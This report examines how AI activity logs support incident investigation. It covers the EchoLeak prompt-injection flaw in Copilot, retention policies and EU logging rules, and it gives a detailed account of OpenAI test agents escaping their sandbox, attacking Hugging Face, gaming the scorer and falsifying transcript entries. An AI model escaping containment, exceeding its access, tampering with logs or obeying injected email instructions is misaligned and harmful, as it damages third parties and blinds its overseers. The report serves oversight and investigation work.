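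An investigator needs the exact settings and access to the model mainly to rerun the incident. With the same model version and random seed, the investigator can remove a suspicious web page and see whether the agent still misbehaves. Even a complete record of the original events would not show this, because the agent never ran without the page.

Reports about attacks need still more detail. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, gathered the views of 23 experts on what companies should report when somebody compromises an agent. They add everything the agent reads from or writes to its memory, the messages it exchanges with other agents, a record of who delegated each task to whom, and whose identity and permissions the agent used for each tool call. Some of this material may disappear as soon as the agent finishes, so a company may have to save it during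 the run.

More detail doesn't always make a log easier to interpret. Pustozerova and colleagues give the example of a web agent whose log records a click on a certain region of the page. An investigator wants to know that the agent clicked the "approve" button. In the full record, the index would have to link the region to the button.

### EchoLeak

Ezell and colleagues also tried their list on a real case, a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to its users' email. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions, and Copilot would reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Researchers reported the flaw to Microsoft, which fixed it in 2025.

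Ezell and colleagues could use public information to describe what happened, but not to fully explain it. Copilot's scaffolding had failed to block both the incoming malicious email and the outgoing confidential data, but Microsoft had not published the scaffolding's design, so outsiders could not tell why both checks failed. They also knew little about what wording an attacker's email would need to succeed. The model may have treated the attacker's instructions as the user's, or it may have identified them as malicious and followed them anyway.

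It is unclear whether the model could tell the two sets of instructions apart, and the repair depends on the answer. If it couldn't, Microsoft would need a better way to mark text from strangers. If it could, Microsoft would need to change how the model responds to instructions it has already identified as malicious. A filter that blocked the researchers' email might leave either weakness in place, and outsiders could not check whether it had.

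To settle the matter, investigators would need the email Copilot took in, the prompts the scaffolding built from it, the output and the model's chain of thought. They would also need the change logs for Microsoft's defences before and after the fix. Microsoft may well have all of this. If so, the record already exists but outsiders lack access to it, and recording more of the world would not help them.

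Public databases of AI incidents, such as the AI Incident Database and a similar one at the OECD, have the same problem. They draw on news stories and voluntary submissions, which rarely include activity logs. Ezell and colleagues describe two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle. Another vehicle's unexpected braking triggered one, and a misread stop sign triggered the other. A database with only the outline of each accident might put both in the same category despite their different causes.

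### How long developers keep logs

The retention periods below come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* and *How long do you store my data?*, and from OpenAI's and Google Cloud's documentation. The figure for Google's Gemini API comes from Google's *Abuse monitoring* as of February 2026. An API lets other companies' software use a model.

| Service | What the company keeps | How long |
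|---|---|---|
| Anthropic API, standard terms | Prompts and responses | Up to 30 days |
| Anthropic, chats flagged for breaking its rules | Prompts and responses | Up to 2 years |
| Anthropic, consumer chats | Conversations | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| OpenAI API | Logs for monitoring abuse | Up to 30 days |
| Google, Gemini API | Prompts, context and responses | 55 days |
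| Google Cloud, suspicious activity | Prompts | Up to 90 days |
| Google Cloud, "Advanced AI" models | All prompts and responses | Up to 30 days |

Developers keep some logs much longer than others. Anthropic's *API and data retention* gives a default retention period of six years for transcripts of sessions that business customers run on their own machines, in apps such as Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. OpenAI deletes API logs after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them. Developers also keep records of suspected abuse longer than records of ordinary use, which makes sense if they are looking for abuse. But if their software fails to flag an incident, they will usually delete its records on the shorter schedule.

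Many business customers want their AI supplier to store nothing. Under a zero-retention agreement, the developer does not keep prompts and responses after processing them. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* lists the settings that customers have to change to achieve this, but some features store data regardless. Google's Deep Research agent, for instance, keeps session data for seven days unless the customer deletes it sooner. An agent that works for hours has to save its progress, so agents may leave more records than simple chatbots do.

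Ezell and colleagues accept that zero retention may make a thorough investigation impossible. They suggest that developers offer it only to carefully chosen customers, which should at least reduce misuse.

In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping all prompts and responses for its most capable models for 30 days. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question, hoping that one gets through, and each variation may look harmless by itself. Anthropic's staff can read the stored prompts and responses only through a controlled process, for example after software flags a conversation, and a log they cannot alter records each access.

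OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system in which the customer stores the conversations and OpenAI's software searches them for patterns. OpenAI's staff see only the type and severity of an alert. The customer sees the whole alert and can choose to share the conversation behind it. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this system with Anthropic's rule.

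Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published in September, announced a similar system after many customers, especially in regulated industries, found it hard to use models with data retention. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the 30-day rule was still the default in late November 2026, but eligible customers could temporarily have zero retention while they waited for the new system.

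Both companies have therefore concluded that they need to search across many interactions, and that conclusion supports keeping more AI logs. Neither company's announcement gives figures for how much misuse these searches have exposed, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

The new systems also change who can investigate. Anthropic's alerts go to the customer, whose staff decide what to do next. That should work well if a thief has stolen the customer's password, but less well if the customer is misusing the model. Anthropic's real-time checks still apply to all traffic, and OpenAI reserves the right to retain and read a particular customer's flagged content when it needs to investigate a severe risk. But in an ordinary incident, the customer would have the prompts and tool information and the developer would have the system documentation, so an investigator would need both to cooperate.

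### The European logging duties

The European Union's AI Act will require some organisations to keep logs for longer. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers of these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26(6) requires the same of organisations that use the systems.

These duties do not apply yet. As Pustozerova and colleagues explain, the EU has postponed them until 2 December 2027 for systems whose use makes them high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. For AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Many ordinary agents, including one that tidies a company's files, would probably belong to neither group.

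The six-month minimum is much longer than the 30 days that many developers keep logs now, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that it may still be too short to capture an attack that builds up gradually. Suppose an attacker plants one harmless-looking note in an agent's memory in January and another in March, and in August the agent combines them and leaks a file. A company that keeps logs only for the minimum period will have deleted January's log in July, so an investigator will find the record of the March note but not the January one.

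The three articles also do not explicitly require logs to include tool calls, changes to memory or delegation between agents, so a company might comply and still lack the entries that would explain an incident.

A separate duty to report serious incidents, in Article 73, has applied since 2 August 2026. It covers a vulnerability such as EchoLeak only if somebody exploits the flaw and causes a kind of harm that the law lists.

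Under the data minimisation principle in European data protection law, however, an organisation should collect and keep only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. An agent's transcript may include a customer's address, a patient's symptoms or a colleague's salary, and most transcripts will never be part of an investigation. Pustozerova and colleagues say that nobody has yet studied in depth the trade-off between keeping records for oversight and minimising personal data.

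Companies could partly solve this problem by disclosing less than they store. Ezell and colleagues suggest including redacted logs in incident reports and giving investigators fuller versions on request. Fewer people would then see private information, but the company would still have to store it, and data minimisation applies to storage too. Ezell and colleagues also suggest keeping logs for longer when an agent does risky work, such as making purchases from a user's account. Longer storage is easier to justify in these cases because the company can say in advance why it needs the data.

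The full record would be much harder to justify because it would store everybody's conversations before anyone knew how they would be used, which data minimisation is meant to prevent.

### Following a chain of actions across organisations

A meeting of scientists, AI companies and government institutes in Singapore in May 2026 produced ten principles for managing AI agents. One is auditability, which means that authorised people can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions while it is working and afterwards.

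Under this principle, the developer builds a log of the agent's inputs, tool calls, results and reasoning, including plans it rejected. The organisation that deploys the agent protects the log, ideally in a tamper-evident form, and sets up alerts. Users should also be able to see what the agent did on their behalf. If several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them has to make sure their logs fit together.

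This is feasible inside one company, but two companies' agents may have no common coordinator. In that case, each company logs its own agents, but nobody can join the logs. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, calls this a broken attribution chain.

In one of their examples, a company authorises an agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware and lets it negotiate with a seller's agent for several days. Partway through, someone at the company realises the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. The agent checked its limit only once, at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit.

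The buyer's access system would show when the limit changed, and the buyer's transcript would show that the agent never checked it again. But only the seller's log would show what information the seller's agent had when it accepted the order. If the companies' clocks were out of sync, or they used different names for the same agent, an investigator might struggle to put the events in order.

Reid and colleagues propose three remedies. Every agent would have an identity that others could trace to a responsible person or organisation, the companies would share a tamper-evident log, and each company would sign the entries for its own agents. A company could not later deny having vouched for an entry it had signed, though the entry could still be false.

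Some problems are visible only in combined logs. Reid and colleagues describe pricing agents that work for competing sellers in an online marketplace. Each agent learns from experience that its rivals match price cuts and often follow price rises, so prices settle well above the competitive level. The agents never message each other, and a search of the sellers' communications would find nothing. An investigator would have to read the agents' chains of thought or compare prices across the whole market.

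This is an advantage of a record that spans organisations. But the marketplace's operator could provide it without a record of everything, by collecting the prices and making sellers share the relevant logs as a condition of trading. This is harder on the open internet, where an agent may not know who controls the agent it is dealing with, or even whether the other party is an agent, and no operator can make both sides keep a log.

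### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Auditability concerns what authorised people can see, and until recently almost nobody outside a developer's own staff had broad access to its internal records. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its employees. It compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

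OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire as the assessors. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements could fill some of the gaps that Ezell and colleagues found in EchoLeak. An assessor with access to transcripts, change logs and the model itself can test explanations that outsiders can only guess at. METR had already investigated OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic was planning a review with METR of cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

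The limits on scope probably matter more than the redactions. Assessors have already read the evidence behind any paragraph OpenAI removes from a report and can take it into account, but they may never learn that evidence outside the agreed scope exists. They also depend on agreements with the companies they assess, whereas a bank examiner has legal powers. None of them can inspect logs that a customer controls without the customer's agreement.

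### Missing records and missing access

Some of these gaps exist because nobody kept the evidence. The missing evidence includes conversations under zero-retention agreements, logs that expired before anyone noticed an incident, and changes to an agent's memory that the company never logged. A larger record would help here, but most of the additions would fall within the AI-log scope, and some within the user scope. These logs are cheap to keep and search, so customers' privacy is probably a bigger obstacle than cost.

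Other gaps exist because the people who need the evidence can't see it. EchoLeak is probably an example. Outsiders also lack developers' change logs, training details and scaffolding code. A record that contained all of these would make no difference if companies such as Microsoft or OpenAI could still decide who searched their parts of it. A law that gave investigators the right to search those parts could give them the same right over the logs that companies already have.

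When AI agents from different companies make a deal, each company may have a good log of its own agent, but an investigator needs access to both logs and a way to match their entries. A single index of everything would match them. Shared identities and signed logs could do the same for a particular market, without including anyone who doesn't trade there.

Little in the list by Ezell and colleagues would require recording people away from their computers. Their approach comes partly from aviation, where investigators examine management decisions, but the list doesn't include meetings or internal email. As with the deleted database, such records would mostly explain what people did, not why a model followed instructions in a malicious email.

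Even complete records and full access may not be enough to explain why a model behaves as it does. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI had the logs, the documentation and the model, and could run any test it liked. It still offered only a hypothesis, that several changes that had each looked beneficial "may have played a part" when combined.

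## The July 2026 Hugging Face break-in as a test of what logs can show

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three groups then reconstructed the events from different records. Hugging Face had the logs of its own servers and some that the agents had left elsewhere. OpenAI had its internal systems and the agents' transcripts. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied the material OpenAI gave them.

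We can use three accounts to trace the evidence from the first sign of trouble and examine what stopped people from acting on it. Sometimes the record was missing, but more often somebody had it and had not linked it to another record, was not looking at it, or did not act on it.

### The break-in

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a piece of software using one particular flaw. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes, or isolated computing environments. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages from an internal service called Artifactory. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

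Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They found they could use Artifactory to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. According to METR, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They first used login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, then exploited flaws in Hugging Face's systems. They took private source code and many internal credentials.

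### Three warnings at OpenAI

In the first known request for help, on May 12, an agent that lacked a file left a note on Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. By May 26, agents had reached the internet through the same service. Around that time, a team inside OpenAI saw in the records that an agent was using the message board and getting internet access that the rules did not allow. OpenAI does not say what the team did next.

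On June 26, agents gained administrator access to Artifactory. A day later, a security tool raised an alert because something inside the research network was scanning the network for openings. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

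On that occasion, the responders had the log and had linked the alert to its cause. They lacked either the judgment or the authority to stop the test, and OpenAI does not explain which. The test itself may have misled them, because agents are supposed to hack in ExploitGym and a hacking alert during a run therefore has an obvious innocent explanation. Anomaly detection helps little when the expected behaviour looks so much like the attack.

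The next warning came partly by luck. The agents used Artifactory so heavily that it stopped working late on July 4, and the people restoring it the next day noticed signs of an intruder with administrator access. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and fixed the flaw. Responders had identified the message board eight days earlier, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about it or understand its significance, so they could not link two of their own company's investigations. OpenAI resumed the tests on July 7, and within hours agents had reached the internet again through a different flaw.

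Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes only that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, which is less than Constantin's title, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026), claims. The difference matters because the agents responsible for the break-in started work on or after July 7, so stopping the June run would not by itself have prevented it. To prevent it, OpenAI would have had to keep the tests switched off until it understood how agents were communicating.

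OpenAI's training logs contained more evidence that nobody had looked for. After the break-in, OpenAI used AI to search the reasoning from past training and test runs, and studied millions of runs in all. In one training run that helped produce the main model involved, agents probed their surroundings more often as training went on, and serious cases of unauthorised communication rose sharply. In some cases, training had rewarded the behaviour. OpenAI found this only because it had kept the logs. If it had deleted them after 30 days, as many developers do with customers' data, the runs from mid-May would have disappeared before it connected its agents with the break-in.

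OpenAI's earlier monitoring mainly covered its staff's coding agents. It now has AI monitors reading the chains of thought of both those agents and agents in research tests. OpenAI says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made the judgment when it already knew what to look for, and it gives no false-positive rate.

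The June 27 alert came two weeks before the breach, while an alert from the new monitors might have come only a day or so before it. A new rule for responding to alerts may therefore matter more than the monitors. OpenAI expects responders who are paged to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also working out who has the right to decide on a shutdown.

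### Detection and reconstruction at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company caught the intrusion. The company uses a language model to separate real signals from everyday noise in its servers' security data. The alarm came from several signals that fitted together, as one would expect from the arithmetic of combining sources. Hugging Face does not say how many false alarms the system produces.

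The agents first extracted secrets from a Hugging Face server early on Saturday, July 11, and the company cut off their access on Monday, July 13, so they still had most of a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that serious signals reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that attention was also lacking. OpenAI's alerts of June 27, July 5 and July 19 all fell on weekends too.

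Most of the attacking agents had already stopped by the time Hugging Face shut them out. A large share stopped at the same time, at about 01:30 UTC on July 12, and all eleven that an AI analysis identified as the main coordinators had stopped by early that day. METR could not establish why, but suspects that an outside process killed them. A log from the software that ran the tests would probably show why, but without one nobody can say how much further the agents would have got.

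Hugging Face then ran its own AI agents over the attacker's log of more than 17,000 events. The agents rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials the attacker had touched and separated real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours rather than the usual days.

Hugging Face had first tried leading commercial models. The analysis required sending them many real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company. METR had trouble with similar filters until OpenAI let it use a model without them. An investigator with a log this large therefore needs permission to use a capable model as well as to see the log.

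Hugging Face also needed some luck to get the log. Its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the agents had taken over a sandbox belonging to another company's customer and used it as a base. While fighting off the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that sandbox and matched them with its own. The combined account covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. If the agents had deleted those logs or chosen a base that Hugging Face could not reach, the company would have had only the records from its own servers.

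Even this log did not show who was behind the attack. On July 16 Hugging Face still did not know which model the agents ran on. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the company went to the police before it knew the models were OpenAI's.

The agents' motive was also hard to infer from their actions. Hugging Face believed that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to their test. METR, which had the agents' chains of thought, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour found that 97 mentioned the scorer. It classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60, and solutions or other agents' transcripts for about 30. METR did not have time to check these figures carefully. OpenAI had the same transcripts and more, yet its report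 describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Chains of thought narrow the possible explanations, but people can still interpret them differently.

Anyone who took the transcripts at face value would also have wrongly concluded that the scorer was checking them for cheating. The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them, because they had read a paper that described such a check. According to METR, OpenAI had not switched the check on, and the agents could have passed by submitting answers they had worked out on the second day. Investigators could learn this only from someone who knew how OpenAI had set up the test. Ezell and colleagues included this kind of system documentation in their list.

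### How the two companies connected their evidence

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the intruder had reached any of its data. Hugging Face had a detailed log of the attack but had not identified the attacker, and neither company realised that OpenAI had the attacker's transcripts.

OpenAI's next alert came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, about five in the morning in San Francisco, when a security tool flagged unusual requests from accounts associated with Artifactory. By then, agents were breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors.

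On July 20 responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke them and learned that it had already done so. Two of the credentials matched ones that Hugging Face had replaced during its own investigation. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside account. These matches convinced OpenAI that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident.

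All the necessary records existed by July 13, but no one connected them for another week. That delay is the best evidence in the case for a shared index, because a search across both companies' logs would probably have found the matching credentials within minutes. Hugging Face may have had a clue as early as July 10, when its systems rejected some of the agents' requests as automated traffic because they came from an OpenAI server.

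However, the two companies could have made the connection without pooling all their records, since they made it by comparing a few credentials, a server name and an account name. Companies could exchange lists of such items after every break-in, with the credentials scrambled so that a recipient could recognise a match but not use them. OpenAI would still have had to check the list against its own research systems, which it had no particular reason to suspect on July 17. An index that ran the check automatically would have done so without anyone having to think of it.

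### The METR and Redwood investigation

The three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had a copy of the message board and a growing set of transcripts with the original chains of thought.

| Visit | Transcripts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, later about 285 | The researchers could not tell how complete the set was |
| August 5–6 | About 285 | They found that most of the relevant activity was missing |
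| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | They could follow projects from one agent to another, and they found falsified entries |

OpenAI had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of particular steps in the attack. To test whether the set was complete, the researchers randomly sampled 100 messages from the message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the researchers could find the author of only three of those. OpenAI later repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated the set's coverage at roughly 30%.

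For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simpler search for any agent in the tests that had used the main message board. This time the researchers traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that had produced them, and nearly all the others to a likely author. They concluded that they now had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

The fuller set of transcripts corrected some basic mistakes. Until the third visit, the researchers had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was the name of an agent. A later agent with nearly the same name had handed out hundreds of assignments. OpenAI had held the missing transcripts all along, so the researchers needed a better search and access to its results, not a larger store. They could measure how much was missing by checking the transcripts against the message board, which was a separate record. Auditors could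 make the same comparison wherever two systems record the same events.

The transcripts themselves also lacked times for individual actions, giving only approximate start and end times. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the missing timestamps with the time and computing power available. The researchers estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the time. In about 139,000 checks, the typical error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, though the worst was about nine hours out. The checks also came disproportionately from stretches where agents had often seen the time.

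Most transcripts were also missing small pieces. When an agent's sandbox reset itself, the reset erased the latest part of the transcript and returned the agent to an earlier state. One agent noted in its reasoning that it had evidently written messages it could not remember sending. The messages were still on the board, but the actions that produced them were missing from the transcript.

The researchers received little evidence from before July 6. OpenAI told them that moving to a fresh copy of Artifactory on that date had erased the earlier messages, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also says that the message board was wiped. However, OpenAI's technical report says that the company preserved the old system's storage, so the messages may survive. METR saw only one transcript from that period.

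The researchers could not rerun the incident either, because about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI locked away afterwards. OpenAI had good reason to be cautious, but as a result outsiders could not test, for example, whether the same agents would have attacked if their tasks had been possible.

The work used roughly $400,000 of API credits, or about $300 per transcript. At the price of ten cents per million tokens assumed for the index, a single pass over a transcript of ten million tokens would cost $1. METR's cost was higher partly because it used a leading model and partly because it ran twelve searches over the full set and followed up the results. OpenAI provided the credits for free and eventually let the researchers process 400 million tokens a minute, ten times the original limit. Few outside investigators could have done this work without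 help from the company they were investigating.

### Falsified entries

METR found that over 7% of the transcripts (at least 96) contained small falsified entries, which did not match what had happened. All the falsifications it found were experiments and easy to spot. At least a fifth of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and in every case METR saw, they wanted to fool the automated scorer rather than people.

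OpenAI gives a more reassuring account, saying that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. But METR found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI had given it. Neither report explains the discrepancy, and they may be describing different logs.

METR could not rule out that better forgeries went undetected, because a successful one would look like an ordinary log entry. It thinks they are unlikely, since it would expect to have seen some attempts of intermediate quality. The agents also made no effort to falsify their chains of thought, where they often described the tampering in plain terms. Some seem to have assumed that nobody logged their reasoning, and overseers could not count on future agents to assume the same.

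The message board was probably intact, though again METR could not be certain. Agents sometimes tried to edit or delete messages, and METR saw no attempt succeed. But OpenAI copied the board on July 20, a day after agents gained control of the machines hosting it. An earlier copy, stored where the agents could not reach it, would have removed the doubt.

### Errors by the AI analysts

Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack.

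These AI analysts made mistakes that the researchers missed for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a graph. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to follow and did not always highlight the most important findings. The researchers had to take much of it on trust.

The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description, and the AI that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers then asked a second analyst, running on the same model, to check the first one's work. It showed the same bias, suggesting that the first analyst might have overstated the problem because the other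 agents on the message board had approved the plan.

The results also depended on how the researchers framed each search. A strict search found that 20% of agents were interested in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier searches with looser criteria found around 50%. The first search for deception missed all the falsified entries. A search for agents that had thought of alerting a human returned ten cases, of which only three to six were genuine, and none of those agents alerted anyone.

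METR saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied about its fellow agents, but is not confident it would have noticed. It believes a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors. Such a person would have needed far longer than six days. Hugging Face had already shown that an unrelated model could analyse this kind of material, so having GLM-5.2 review a sample of the transcripts would have been a useful check.

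### Why this case may be unrepresentative

The agents made the investigators' job easier because they signed their messages with names, explained their reasoning and rarely tried to hide from people. One wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." Agents that wanted to avoid human attention would leave a less helpful record, and if they succeeded, there would be no case to study.

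OpenAI had also switched off many of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. It later found that its standard product settings could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack the systems around the test. Ordinary customers' agents may therefore cause quite different incidents.

The case also doesn't show how often such alerts matter, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar ones turned out to be harmless. If there were thousands, stopping the tests every time would have made testing almost impossible, even though stopping them on June 27 looks obviously right in hindsight.

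The outside investigation depended on OpenAI's goodwill as well. OpenAI agreed the questions in advance, and the questions excluded its own response, the earlier incidents in training and the later attack on its infrastructure. It also limited METR to thirty quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes it. But METR also admits it worried that harsh treatment might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and says this influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) calls the limits of the investigation more frightening than the details of the attack.

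### What wider recording would have added

Better machine records would have helped most. Accurate times, unbroken transcripts and a log of why the agents stopped on July 12 would have filled gaps without recording anyone's private life. Hugging Face's server logs were as important as the transcripts, but they are not strictly activity logs of an AI system. A record limited to AI activity logs would therefore need to expand to include logs from the systems that agents touch.

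Records outside both companies also contributed. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, which a group of independent investigators published in September, relies entirely on public information. The group reports many previously unknown behaviours, including that the agents ignored a warning from Hugging Face, searched the company's internal chat for information about their test and tried to remove traces of their work. METR had found only weak evidence that agents wanted to hide from people, and the public traces may call that finding into question. These traces were available because the agents had used public websites to store and pass on data.

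At the user scope, the important records were the instructions OpenAI's researchers had given the agents. The researchers had told each agent to use only the specified flaw. The instructions helped rule out the possibility that a person had ordered the attack, which Hugging Face could not do at first. OpenAI already had these instructions, and any reasonable activity log would include them.

The reports leave the most questions unanswered at the organisation scope. They don't explain why the on-call staff let the June run continue, what the team that saw the message board in May did about it, or what the people who approved the restart on July 7 knew. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report contains essentially no direct quotations of the models' reasoning and none of its employees' reasoning.

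Some of this came out through a leak. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two employees had emailed top executives months before the break-in, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible to keep releases on schedule. According to the employees, OpenAI added no new security measures.

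Those executives had already received a warning in writing, so they did not need a recording of every meeting to get one. Such a recording could have helped outsiders hold them to account, and it might have shown whether the pressure to release on time also influenced the June 27 decision. The leaders who handled the July outage, by contrast, did not know what their own responders had found. They would probably have learned about the message board from a searchable archive of incident reports. OpenAI could build such an archive without recording conversations. It could also require anyone who lets a test continue after an alert to write down the reason.

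Written reasons can be incomplete or self-serving, so they would not reveal everything that a recording of the discussion might. But the two employees had emailed their concerns, and they might have been more guarded if they had expected colleagues, investigators and courts to search every word they said at work.

A record of all human experience would have added very little to the investigation. The lack of footage from homes or streets doesn't seem to have held up any investigator, because the agents did most of their work through computers, which kept logs. They came closest to involving the outside public when one agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get past security. If the first agent had sent the email, the mail system would have kept a copy. If it had persuaded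 the owner by telephone instead, it might have left no such trace, and this case provides no evidence about how investigators would cope with that.

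## Tests of AI systems that search and interpret long records

After the Hugging Face break-in, METR's researchers had to rely on AI analysts that made mistakes, and they couldn't measure how often because nobody knew all the right answers. Controlled tests can measure this because testers first label a record by hand or plant something in it, then count how often an AI finds what they know is there.

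### From a recording to an answer

Suppose an engineer tells a colleague in a corridor, "I'll leave the agent's admin access on until Friday." Months later, an investigator asks the index who let the agent keep its administrator rights. Getting from the recording to the answer takes five steps, and each can lose information.

First, software transcribes the sound. It may transcribe "admin" as "add-in", and it omits the tone of voice that might have shown the engineer was joking. For video, a model writes captions, and a later search of the captions will miss any object they leave out.

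Next, a model summarises the text. *EgoMemReason* (2026), a test built on several days of first-person video, uses both a detailed timeline of each clip and a coarser outline of each day. The timeline might keep the engineer's sentence, while the outline might record only that two colleagues talked about the agent.

The third step is embedding. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a model assigns to a passage, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Software often compares two lists, a and b, by the cosine of the angle between them:

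similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A score of 1 means the lists point in the same direction. "Leave the admin access on" and "don't revoke its administrator rights" share almost no words but should score highly. "Until Friday" and "until Thursday" will probably score highly too, which is a problem because they name different days.

In the fourth step, retrieval, the software turns the investigator's question into a list of numbers and fetches the passages closest to it, perhaps twenty of them. If people at the company discussed admin access 500 times that year, the right conversation may not be among those fetched. Retrieval is harder when a question depends on time. *EgoCITE* (2026) classed 76% of the questions in one test about a week of daily life as depending on time, and proposes a retrieval method that takes time into account.

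Finally, a model interprets the retrieved passages. It might answer that the engineer removed the access on Friday, although the sentence shows only that the engineer meant to.

If each of five steps preserves the necessary detail 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the detail survives all five 77% of the time. An AI that reads a whole transcript can skip the middle steps, as in most tests of agents' transcripts. But that is practical only when the investigator already knows which transcript to open.

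### Finding an item in weeks of video

*EgoMonth* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on about 300 hours of first-person video from 20 volunteers, each recorded over a period of 20 to 120 days. Annotators wrote 1,443 questions, such as where an object was last seen or how often something happened, each with four possible answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, averaging 71.8% across 14 kinds of question. Three people who watched the videos averaged 94.2%, and guessing would score 25%.

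The models did best on habits and personality, where the same clue recurs and missing one instance matters little. They did worse at finding a single event and worst when they had to combine several pieces of evidence. Some models scored close to chance on routes and directions. Chen, Hu and colleagues call the models "lossy summarizers rather than faithful memorizers". An investigator usually needs to find a single event, while habits would be more useful to an advertiser or someone compiling a profile of a suspect.

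Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, so today's best models would probably score much higher. But the test was also easier than working with a real archive would be, because the researchers had removed long stationary stretches and monotonous activities, which would make up much of anyone's recorded life. They kept about 15 hours per volunteer, or less than an hour a day.

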